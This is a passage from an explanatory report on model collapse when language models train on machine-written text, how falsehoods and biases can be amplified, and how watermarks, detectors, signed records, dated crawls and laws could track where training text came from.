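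They measured the damage with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it had to pick from 20 equally likely ones. When later generations received none of the original articles, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. (The paper elsewhere gives 34, not 20, for the model trained on real articles and doesn't explain the difference.) The damage was minor when each generation also trained on a random tenth of the originals. Even 28 is far better than the 115 that OPT-125m scored before training on any of these articles.

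The sample text looks much worse than the numbers. Shumailov and colleagues gave each generation a passage about who designed medieval church towers:

- **Generation 0**, trained on real articles, wrote about Revival architecture. It already contradicted itself, describing an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century".
- **Generation 1** mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.
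- **Generation 5** listed languages, from English to Kyrgyz.
- **Generation 9** wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

This is one example, and the software's use of beam search probably made it worse. Beam search keeps the few most promising continuations at each step, which favors likely, often repetitive text. When Shumailov and colleagues penalized repetition to test whether it was the cause, perplexity doubled compared with the original, because the penalty pushed the models toward less suitable words.

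### Why rare content disappears first

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error:

- **Statistical approximation error** comes from finite samples. A collection of model output is only a sample of what the model could have written, so some things are missing by chance.
- **Functional expressivity error** comes from a model that can't represent the data. If the data form two separate humps and the model can draw only one, it has to put probability between them, where there is little or no data.
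- **Functional approximation error** comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best version of the model even with unlimited data.

The first is the main one. Suppose that one sentence in a collection of 100 mentions a ferry that crossed the river before the bridge opened. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new sentences, each with a 1% chance of mentioning the ferry. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A fact that appears in ten of the 100 sentences has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of being lost, or about 0.003%.

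Once no sentence mentions the ferry, the next model can't learn about it. If each new model writes another 100 sentences, the chance that the ferry has disappeared after ten rounds is about 84%. Real collections are much larger, but they also contain many facts that appear on only a page or two.

Chance can also eliminate one of two versions of a fact. Shumailov and colleagues show that if each generation exactly reproduces the proportions in its sample and receives no other text, eventually only one version survives. The chance that a version survives equals its original share. Three of the ten sentences about the bridge gave the wrong year, 1877, so it would end up as the only year in 30% of cases, even though no model in the line is biased toward it. With a large collection, this would take an enormous number of rounds.

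When models lose rare content, they lose rare falsehoods as well as rare truths. But later generations in the Nature experiment also produced text that the first model would almost never have written, so new errors appeared as old content disappeared.

### A worked model of amplification

Copying on its own doesn't make a falsehood more common on average. For that, models have to favor likely answers, as chatbot software often does. The following rule is an illustration of this, not a measurement. Let e be the share of texts on some question that state a falsehood. A model trained on them states it with share

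f(e) = e² / (e² + (1 − e)²)

The rule squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a one-token answer, chatbot software does exactly this at a temperature of 0.5. (Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens.)

Each new model then trains on the previous model's output, with or without human text. The table gives the share of false texts in the training data:

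| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Half model output, half human text that stays at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Model output only, starting from a minority | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Plain copying, f(e) = e | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the first row, each round squares the odds, so odds of 3 to 2 in favor of the falsehood become 9 to 4, then 81 to 16. The third row follows the same rule, but the falsehood starts below 50%, so it shrinks. A preference for likely answers therefore improves accuracy on questions that most texts get right and reduces it on the rest.

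In the second row, human text stops the falsehood from growing, but only after it has become more common than it is among people. Its rate in the training data settles at 0.75, and the model trained on them states it 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people. If only a tenth of each round were human text, the rate in the training data would settle at 0.96. In the Nature experiment, a tenth was enough to limit the damage to perplexity, so a good perplexity score does not guarantee that a particular falsehood has not become more common.

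The true f surely differs between questions and between models. The curve happens to lie close to the earlier results for a consistent false rule in mathematics. With 60% and 80% of the text false, the formula gives 69% and 94%, while the experiment found 72% and 90%. But that experiment recorded which solution the models assigned a higher probability, not what they wrote, and it covered only one generation.

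The human share may also change. People can adopt the falsehood from chatbots' answers, which would push the second row above 0.75, and a well-publicised correction would lower it.

### Replacing old text or adding to it

The main reply to the Nature experiment is that developers don't throw away their old text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, this collection replaced the previous one, and in the other it was added to all the earlier text. A fresh model then trained on the result.

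Replacing the text made the models worse in every set-up. By the eighth round, one was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". These models picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, so beam search can't be the only cause of collapse. Lowering the temperature sped up the decline. When the researchers added new text to the collection instead of replacing it, the error on the original kind of story stayed the same or fell. Models trained on an equally large collection of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly, so having more text didn't explain the difference.

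Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for a much simpler kind of model, linear regression. Each generation fits a linear relationship to data and produces new data with random noise added. The error after n rounds is

replacing: C × n

adding: C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always less than 1.65 × C

where C depends on the amount of noise, the number of inputs and the sample size. After ten rounds the error is 10 × C with replacement and about 1.55 × C with addition. Adding works better because the data from round i make up only 1/i of the collection at that point. Their noise shifts the model by 1/i as much, and since the error is squared, it grows by only 1/i².

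The proof assumes that the original data stay in the collection, that each round adds the same amount, and that the noise is independent from round to round and averages zero. The last assumption matters most for false claims. Random noise makes the model's estimates too high in one round and too low in another, but a preference for the majority answer shifts them in the same direction every time.

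Suppose that people wrote the first collection, 60% of it false, and that each model adds as much text as that collection contained, following the squared rule. The false share of the whole collection rises to 65%, 69% and 72% in the first three rounds, and the tenth model trains on a collection that is 84% false. The human text remains in the collection but makes up less of the total each round. Without new human text or corrections, the false share keeps rising slowly towards 100%.

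The experiments have limits too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data came from models, and stories for small children contain few obscure facts for a model to lose. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that generates faces, the error rose slowly even when they kept the old images. The faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

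Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, labelled 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of the term. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and saw no collapse because the error had stopped rising.

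The Nature experiment has a similar ambiguity. In an earlier version of that paper, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error rose, fell again and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They accept that losing rare content is a real danger, but think that the catastrophic versions depend on developers deleting all their data after each round. Meta's Llama models, for example, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version, 2 trillion in the second and 15 trillion in the third. (Two of the paper's researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, had also worked on the study that recommends adding data, so they are partly defending their own result.)

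An error that stops growing can still be large. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) objects that adding every round's output brings in so much synthetic data that the final model does worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites studies in which fresh real data in every round prevented collapse. That remedy resembles the second row of the table, where the falsehood's share stops growing but doesn't return to its original level.

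### Which parts of language disappear

Two experiments from 2026 tested what happens to grammar. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compare models with people who learn a language from earlier learners and pass it on. They ran ten generations with two models of about 7 billion weights, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. No copy inherited weights from the one before, so any change had to pass through the text.

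In LLaMA-2's output, the rarest quarter of 50 sentence patterns kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic patterns such as simple statements with an object.

Irregular verbs show how a mistake can spread this way. English irregular forms became 42.7% less frequent over the ten generations. By the third generation, the models were writing "wringed" instead of "wrung", while the much more common "went" mostly survived. "Wringed" follows the pattern of most English verbs, so a model that leans towards that pattern will produce it more often as "wrung" gets rarer.

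Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, used smaller models, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to Pythia-2.8B with 2.8 billion, and followed 17 features of their text over ten rounds of training. Each model trained on 3,000 of its own texts per round and kept the changes to its weights. In GPT-2's writing, some features became much more common and others nearly vanished:

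- Connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" rose by 126%.
- Hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%.
- Passives fell by 56%.
- Question marks fell by 92%.

The text looked more sophisticated by some standard measures. On average, words got longer and sentences had deeper grammatical trees. A developer who tracked only these averages could think the writing had improved.

Liu argues that how fast a feature declines depends mainly on how many nested grammatical relations it needs, and only weakly on how common it is. Across all five models, the rate of decline had a correlation of 0.54 with grammatical depth and 0.23 with frequency. Guo and colleagues, however, found a correlation of 0.73 between a pattern's frequency and how long it lasted, which is hard to reconcile with Liu's result. Depth and frequency may both matter, since deeply nested patterns also tend to be rarer.

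The evidence for depth is weaker than those figures make it look. The correlation was not statistically significant in GPT-2 alone, and three shorter GPT-2 runs gave much smaller values. All the prompts were openings of statements, which made questions less likely from the start. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became 44% more common. Exclamation marks almost disappeared from GPT-2's text, even though they need no grammar.

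A control supports the claim that self-training caused the changes. When GPT-2 trained on fresh human text for the same number of rounds, the relationship with depth disappeared (the correlation was 0.04).

Neither experiment tracked a factual claim, and losing grammar is different from losing facts. But a shortage of questions and passive sentences is easier to notice than a missing fact about a ferry, so it may be a useful sign that other rare content is disappearing.

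### Checking text before training on it

Developers usually select synthetic text before they use it. To test whether selection helps, Guo and colleagues ran their experiment with no filter, with a random 70% of each generation's passages, and with the best 70%. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, chose the best passages by scoring each one on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself, and whether it kept its meaning in a summary.

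They then measured how consistently similar meanings appeared in similar sentence structures. Human text scored 0.43. LLaMA-2's unfiltered text started at 0.41, rose to 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With random selection, the score ended at 0.33, statistically indistinguishable from the unfiltered result. Keeping only the best 70% brought the final score to 0.48 and reduced the loss of irregular verb forms from 42.7% to 15.3%.

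So the choice of passages made the difference, not the smaller amount of text. But a passage that states clearly and consistently that the bridge opened in 1877 would pass all three tests.

Suppose that a fact-checking filter in the worked model removes half of the false texts and none of the true ones. In each round, the model squares the odds of the falsehood and the filter then halves them. Over three rounds, a share of 0.60 falls to 0.53, 0.39 and 0.17 instead of rising to 0.96. But a share of 0.70 still grows, to 0.73, 0.79 and 0.87. The filter raises the tipping point from one half to two thirds, so an imperfect filter can stop some falsehoods but not others.

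A checker that has learned the same falsehood won't filter it out, and if it also rejects true texts as mistakes, the falsehood spreads faster. Guo and colleagues recommend a checker from a different model family, and in their follow-up test an unrelated model, Flan-T5-XL, gave the same overall result. Using a different family guards against a checker that rates text like its own more highly, but unrelated models can still share factual errors.

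In theory, selection isn't always necessary to prevent decay. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model in which training on generated data can settle into a stable, structured form without it. The networks in the model are much simpler than language models, and a mistake could persist in the stable result.

### Bias that grows while the text looks fine

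Training on model output may amplify stereotypes. Most nurses are women, so a model that favors likely answers may come to treat a male nurse as a mistake. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and 27,752 biographies from 28 professions.

They first trained the model on the human-written biographies. In each of five further rounds, the model read the first 30 tokens of every biography and wrote the rest, and then trained on the result. To measure bias, they had it read other real biographies and choose between two professions for each person. The gap is the typical difference, in percentage points, between how often the model recognised a profession in men's biographies and in women's. They also gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. A control model kept training on the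 human biographies instead:

| Further rounds | Gap, model text | Exam score, model text | Gap, human text | Exam score, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 12.6 | 40.3% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 11.3 | 38.2% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 12.4 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | – | – |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. Consistent with this, the gap widened in the first round while the exam score hardly moved. But the control model's exam score fell by nearly as much over four rounds, so most of the decline probably came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. The gap is better evidence of a problem with synthetic text, because it grew only in the model trained on its own output.

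The change was especially large for nurses. The model recognised male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female nurses after training on human text, and 43 points less often after five rounds of training on its own text. The gap changed less or moved in the opposite direction for other professions, and the tables give no margins of error.

A person wrote the opening of each synthetic biography, so about half of the text was still human. The half-human case in the worked model also grows and then levels off, but five rounds are too few to tell whether the gap had stopped growing at about 20.

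A second method, in which the model read three real biographies and then wrote a complete new one, gave a less clear result. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then the exam score had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing gets on four-option questions, so the smaller gap may only mean that the model had become worse at the task in general.

Perplexity did not reveal the problem in either case. It improved throughout, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 with the first method, but the researchers measured it on the text the model had just trained on. The improvement showed that this text was becoming easier to predict, as one would expect when a model increasingly repeats itself.

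### From small models to current training

All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and most of them used only synthetic text after the first round. Developers mix human writing into their training data, keep old web crawls and filter what they collect. A decline into nonsense is therefore unlikely in current training.

Making a model larger may not be enough to prevent the subtler effects. In Liu's experiment, the relationship between grammatical depth and decline was strongest in the largest model, which had 2.8 billion weights. Guo and colleagues found losses in a model with 7 billion. They also cite Dohmatob and colleagues, who report strong collapse from small shares of synthetic data, so training on mostly human text isn't automatically safe.

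The experiments also go through generations much faster than the industry does. When model output reaches new models through web pages, ten generations could take a decade or more, which leaves time for people to notice errors and publish corrections. But developers who train models directly on other models' output can go through several generations in a year.

The overall share of machine-written text on the web may be a poor guide to the risk, because the share can vary by subject. If models write a third of new pages, they could still write almost none of the new pages about football results and almost all of those about an obscure medical condition. Each new model would then learn about that condition almost entirely from earlier models' output, even though people wrote most of its training data. Old human pages about the condition would still be in the data, but if there were only a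 few, the model might not learn much from them.

The most useful missing measurement is f. A researcher could invent several hundred facts, set the share of texts that get each one wrong, and train a model on these texts along with ordinary writing. That model would then write new articles on the same subjects to train the next model. Comparing the share of false texts before and after each round, at different temperatures and with different amounts of human text, would show whether models preserve, increase or reduce it.

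## Recording where training text came from

Fresh human text can stop a falsehood from taking over a model's training data, but developers who want to add it have to tell it apart from machine text, which is hard in a web crawl. Common Crawl stores each page's address and the date its crawler fetched it. It does little curation beyond that, which Baack describes as a deliberate policy to keep the archive useful for many kinds of research. Between a tenth and a third of English pages may contain machine text, and the archive has no field for marking them.

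To decide how much to trust a claim, a developer would want to know who or what wrote the text, what sources the writer used, and whether texts that agree were written independently. A full record of each text's sources would also show which texts are independent, since independent texts have no source in common, even indirectly. Most available methods record only who or what wrote the text.

### Five pages from one answer

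Suppose a chatbot writes a long answer about the history of a bridge and gets the opening year wrong, with 1877 instead of 1871. Five web pages follow from it:

1. A travel blogger pastes in the whole answer, including the sentence "The bridge opened in 1877 and replaced a ferry."
2. A newspaper reporter reads the blog and writes, "Ferries carried people across until workers finished the bridge in 1877."
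3. A French website translates the blog: "Le pont a ouvert en 1877 et a remplacé un bac."
4. A teacher reads the newspaper and writes a quiz question, "In what year did the bridge open?", with 1877 as the answer.
5. A museum volunteer, also using the newspaper, adds a line to a timeline: "1877: First carts cross the new bridge."

Developers usually remove duplicates before training. A common method breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words and calculates

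similarity = runs found in both documents / runs found in either

If the result is above a threshold such as 0.8, the software deletes one of the two documents. No two of the five sentences share three words in a row, so their similarity is zero. All five pages stay in the collection and appear to be five sources for 1877.

The method can also make the opposite mistake and delete independent evidence. Suppose two historians look up the bridge in different archives and each publish the same short entry, "The bridge opened in 1871." The software deletes one entry as a duplicate. The training data then contain five pages with the date 1877 and only one with 1871, even though 1871 has two independent origins and 1877 has one.

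Removing duplicates is still worth doing, because otherwise a page that thousands of sites have copied would count thousands of times.

### Google's watermark for its own translations

Google's translation researchers ran into this problem more than ten years before ChatGPT. Their systems learned from pages that exist in two languages, and free translation tools had started to produce many such pages. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, searched the source code of the bilingual pages they had collected for translation plug-ins. Pages with these plug-ins supplied 50.6% of the material for Tagalog and English, 44.5% for Hindi and 41.9% for Galician. A system trained on them would relearn the mistakes of earlier systems, possibly including its own.

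Their remedy was a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words:

1. The translation system produces 100 candidate translations of a sentence.
2. A secret function turns each candidate into a string of 0s and 1s that looks random.
3. The system picks a candidate with unusually many 1s, as long as it isn't much worse than the best one.
4. When Google later finds a page on the web, it applies the same function. Ordinary text gives about as many 1s as 0s, and watermarked text gives more 1s.

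If a page yields 1,000 digits, for instance, chance alone would produce 560 or more 1s only about once in 12,000 pages.

A function that works on whole sentences gives a completely different string if one word changes. Venugopal and colleagues therefore also tried applying it to runs of three to five words, so that an edit affects only the runs around it. With a small, fixed loss of translation quality, this version recognised 77% of the watermarked French text, compared with 85% for whole sentences. It wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 7.5% of unmarked text, depending on the language.

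Those rates are good enough to be useful. If half of a collection is watermarked and the detector catches 80% of that half while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, deleting everything it flags reduces the watermarked share from 50% to about 17%. But the method finds only Google's translations, and Venugopal and colleagues didn't claim that the watermark would survive edits across a whole text.

### SynthID-Text

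Google now watermarks the answers of its chatbot Gemini with a related method, SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. At each position, a secret key and the previous four tokens determine several random-looking scores, each 0 or 1, for every token that could come next. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. Each round pairs the candidates and keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds, for which the software has a shortcut.

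A detector with the same key recalculates the scores and averages them. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text averages more.

Google tested the watermarking method on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some of them left unwatermarked for comparison. The share of positive ratings differed by only 0.01 percentage points between the two groups, so the concern that users would notice is a weak reason for companies not to watermark text.

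The watermark is weak, though, where the model has little choice of next token. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to 1877, nearly all the candidates in the tournament are 1877 and the scores make almost no difference. The pattern is therefore mostly in the wording around a fact, and the museum volunteer who copies only the year from the newspaper copies none of the watermark. Google DeepMind (2024) says the method works best on long, varied responses such as essays.

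To recognise a company's text by its watermark, outsiders also need that company's key or a detection service run by whoever holds it. They can't use this method on text from companies that don't watermark their output. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) point out in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* that people who run a model on their own computers can usually switch the watermark off.

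### How rewording breaks the chain

In most watermarks, a token's score depends on the exact tokens before it. If it depends on the previous four, a token keeps its original score only if it and those four all stay the same. If an editor replaces 20% of the tokens at random, about 33% (0.8⁵) keep their original scores. If the editor replaces half, about 3% do.

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) had a small language model paraphrase watermarked text. An open-source version of SynthID had recognised the watermark in six of 30 original texts, and 58 of the 59 paraphrases of those six lost it. The small number of original texts makes this result less reliable, and the low recognition rate before paraphrasing suggests that the set-up was poor. In a larger study that Tamim and Khan cite, detection of SynthID fell from 99.8% on unaltered text to 49.8% after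 moderate paraphrasing, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for every method in the study.

*VOW* (2026) likewise found that none of the watermarks it compared stayed reliably detectable after a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had paraphrased the text. The results in *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) look better. Its measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Three kinds of watermark started at 0.99 or above:

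| Edit | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|
| Three rounds of paraphrasing | 0.80 to 0.87 |
| Translation into French and back | 0.93 to 0.98 |
| Summary, then expansion to full length | 0.60 to 0.89 |

These figures are more consistent with the less encouraging ones than they seem. Anyone filtering billions of pages has to keep false positives rare. If the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked text follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 catches only about a fifth of the watermarked text at a false positive rate of 1%.

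Better watermarks may be easier to detect after text is reworded or translated. Schäfer and colleagues designed one that gives words of similar meaning similar scores, so a synonym or a translated word often keeps some of the signal. Of the methods they compared, it had the highest detection rates after translation.

Improvements of this kind will not help with the reporter, the teacher or the volunteer. They read a claim and wrote it up in their own words, so only a wrong year passed from the chatbot to their pages.

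A watermark can also turn up in text that the watermarked model didn't write. Tamim and Khan note that a student model trained on watermarked answers can inherit traces of the pattern. Those traces might help a developer who wants to keep a particular teacher's influence out, but they make the watermark a poor record of authorship.

### Detecting text that has no watermark

Detectors look for signs that appear in machine text anyway. Most of them judge one passage at a time. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues wanted to judge a whole collection before training on it, and Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, use three statistics:

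- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly word sequences fall off from common to rare
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is

Model output tends to have a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare sequences, and the three models tend to agree about it. The score is the distance between the collection and a sample of text from before chatbots:

score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

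f holds the collection's three numbers, μ holds their averages in the older text, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. If they vary independently, the formula takes each number's distance from its average in standard deviations, squares it, adds the three squares and takes the square root. Distances of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

In tests with 12 human and 12 generated documents per generator, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.97. The generators had at most 135 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The first method for setting the threshold was supposed to flag 5% of clean text but flagged 21% in three of the six subject areas. A new threshold, set on a separate sample, brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in all six, but most of those test texts came from templates that imitated contracts or clinical notes.

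Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the score with existing detectors or tested it on text from several generations of models. In one experiment, vocabulary alone ranked collections slightly better than the combined score. In another, deleting the most suspicious text didn't improve a model's recall of eight invented facts, because the contaminated text hadn't harmed recall. Deleting three-quarters of the text reduced recall, because by then the filter was removing the facts. Running the three models over a billion tokens would take 150 to 300 days on a single processor core, though faster hardware would shorten that considerably.

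Even a much better detector would be of limited use in the bridge example. It might flag the blog and perhaps the French translation, but it would correctly classify the newspaper article, the quiz and the timeline as human writing.

### Signed records

A publisher can also attach a record to a text when publishing it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains a standard for this. Software calculates a digital fingerprint of a file, adds statements about who made it and with which tools, and signs the record with the publisher's private key. Anyone can check the signature. If somebody changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches.

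The standard lets a record list "ingredients", the earlier works that went into a new one. It is the only method here designed to record derivation. If all five bridge pages had signed records naming their ingredients, a developer could trace them back to one chatbot answer and count it once.

But the volunteer would have to list the newspaper as an ingredient, and the reporter would have to list the blog. Software can record that somebody cropped a photograph, but not that somebody read a web page and remembered a date. Text copied into a new page also normally loses its signed record, and a missing record doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote the page.

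A signature shows only which key signed a text and that nobody has altered the text since. Osmanovic Thunström could have signed her fake papers on bixonimania, and they would have passed every signature check.

### Collections from before ChatGPT

A simpler approach is to use text that is too old to contain chatbot answers. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, list the dates of three widely used collections built from Common Crawl:

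| Collection | Dates of the crawls |
|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 |
| RefinedWeb | 2008 to February 2023 |
| Dolma | May 2020 to June 2023 |

Of the three datasets, only C4 ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A developer can leave the latest crawls out of the other two because Common Crawl dates each crawl.

Old text can contain both machine text, as the Tagalog pages of 2011 show, and errors. GPT-3 had learned "vegetative electron microscopy" by 2020, and most of the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA are older than the web. A frozen collection also goes out of date, so C4 can't contain the news that Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026.

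The dates of crawled text may be more useful than its freedom from AI-generated writing. If a claim about a nineteenth-century bridge appears in a crawl from 2019, ChatGPT can't have invented it. If the claim first appears in 2024, on five pages within a few months, a developer has a reason to look for a common origin. The same reasoning ruled out chatbots as the source of the error in the microscopy papers from 2017 and 2019. A first appearance in 2024 is only a hint that a chatbot invented the claim, since somebody may have found it in an archive that year.

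Newer human text is also becoming harder to collect. Longpre and colleagues studied robots.txt, a file in which website owners state which crawlers they allow. By April 2024, owners of the largest sites in the three collections had fully closed off nearly 45% of the news text to at least one of the organisations in the study, up from 3% a year earlier. These files don't record who or what wrote the text, but they affect what a developer can gather. If crawlers obey them, the next collection will contain less work by reporters, while owners of sites full of machine-written articles may see little reason to keep crawlers out.

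### Source labels in the training data

A developer can delete doubtful text, or put a source label in front of each document and let the model learn how much to take from each source.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) tested source labels using invented biographies. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, a model could store up to 20 times less of the useful part. Putting a domain name in front of the useful documents recovered much of the loss, even though nobody had told the model which domain was the good one. The junk biographies weren't false, but the model saw them too rarely to memorize them. The model therefore learned which source was worth memorizing, and the experiment didn't test whether it could learn which source was accurate.

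Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on real web pages with each page's address placed before its text. They left the addresses out at the end of training so that the finished model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights did as well as an ordinary one trained on 50% more text. At test time, adding an invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved the model's answers to general-knowledge questions. Since the site didn't exist, the model couldn't have learned that it was reliable. The address apparently led the model to produce a style of text that tends to contain correct answers.

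In the bridge example, web addresses could even mislead, because the blog, the newspaper, the French site, the school and the museum have five different ones, and two of them belong to institutions with good reputations. A label such as "from a chatbot answer, by way of a newspaper" would help, but whoever wrote the label would first have to know where the text came from.

Developers know where synthetic text came from when they generate it themselves. They can easily store the model's name, the instructions and the source passage with each document. If a teacher model turns out to have a date wrong or a hidden preference like the one for owls, they can find everything it wrote, which a content filter couldn't do.

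### What the law requires

Several recent laws deal with training data or machine-written text. Legislators wrote them mainly for readers and copyright holders, so the laws give only incidental help to developers deciding whether to exclude a text or how much weight to give it.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, covers the main data sets, the most heavily used web domains and the use of synthetic data. A developer choosing a teacher, a model whose output will be used to train another, could check whether an unreliable site was among the teacher's main sources. The summary doesn't list individual pages, so it can't help the developer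 exclude or weigh a particular article.

**The EU's marking duty.** Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark machine-generated text in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. It took effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that summer gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark could help a developer exclude machine-generated text from training data, if it survives and the developer can read it. It wouldn't help much in deciding how much weight to give a text, because it doesn't identify the sources behind an answer. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. A separate duty to disclose machine-written text on matters of public interest doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

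Since 1 September 2025, China has required services to put a visible label on machine-generated text in many situations, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label identifies the service and gives the content a reference number. Platforms must check for it and warn readers. Of the rules discussed here, China's would help most with excluding machine-generated text from training data, and the service's name could help a little with deciding how much weight to give the text. But pasting the words into a new document removes the metadata, and users can ask for text without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves.

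**California's AB 2013** has required developers of generative AI since 1 January 2026 to publish a general description of their training data, including when they collected it and whether they used synthetic data. The dates could show that a data set was collected before ChatGPT was released. Like the EU summary, the description covers whole data sets and doesn't identify where individual pages came from.

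Tamim and Khan discuss another Californian law, SB 942, which requires a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The law covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's written answer.

None of these laws requires the reporter to name the blog or the volunteer to name the newspaper. Writers routinely copy dates from things they have read, and a law requiring them to record the source each time would be absurd.

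### Objections to relying on origin

Knowing who wrote a text doesn't show whether it is true. Suppose a third of a collection is machine-written, and 6.5% of the machine-written documents and 1.8% of the human-written ones contain an error, as in Yang's best case. Deleting the machine text would lower the share of documents with an error from about 3.4% to 1.8%. It would also discard a third of the collection, and more than 93% of the deleted documents would have had no detected error.

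People also make the same mistakes without help from AI, as the early microscopy papers show. A developer who trusted every page written by a person would keep the newspaper's incorrect date of 1877 and might delete a chatbot's accurate summary of the archives.

This is a strong objection to deleting text because of its author, but a weaker one to recording what the text was derived from. Derivation matters in the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the text. For example, five reporters who copy the same bad press release amount to one source.

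Privacy is a harder problem. A company could most dependably recognise its chatbot's words by keeping every answer and comparing new text with the archive, but Dathathri and colleagues point out that this would mean storing all users' conversations. Signed records could also expose people who have good reason to write anonymously, unless the system lets them sign without giving their names.

Dathathri and colleagues also note that detectors can have higher false-positive rates for non-native speakers. A strict filter may therefore remove human writing by people whom the training data already represent poorly. Large publishers can pay for software that signs every article, but a village history society probably can't. If developers gave signed pages more weight, the society's careful page about the bridge could count for less than a national newspaper's copy of a chatbot answer. Developers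 can reduce that risk by not treating a missing record as a sign of poor quality.
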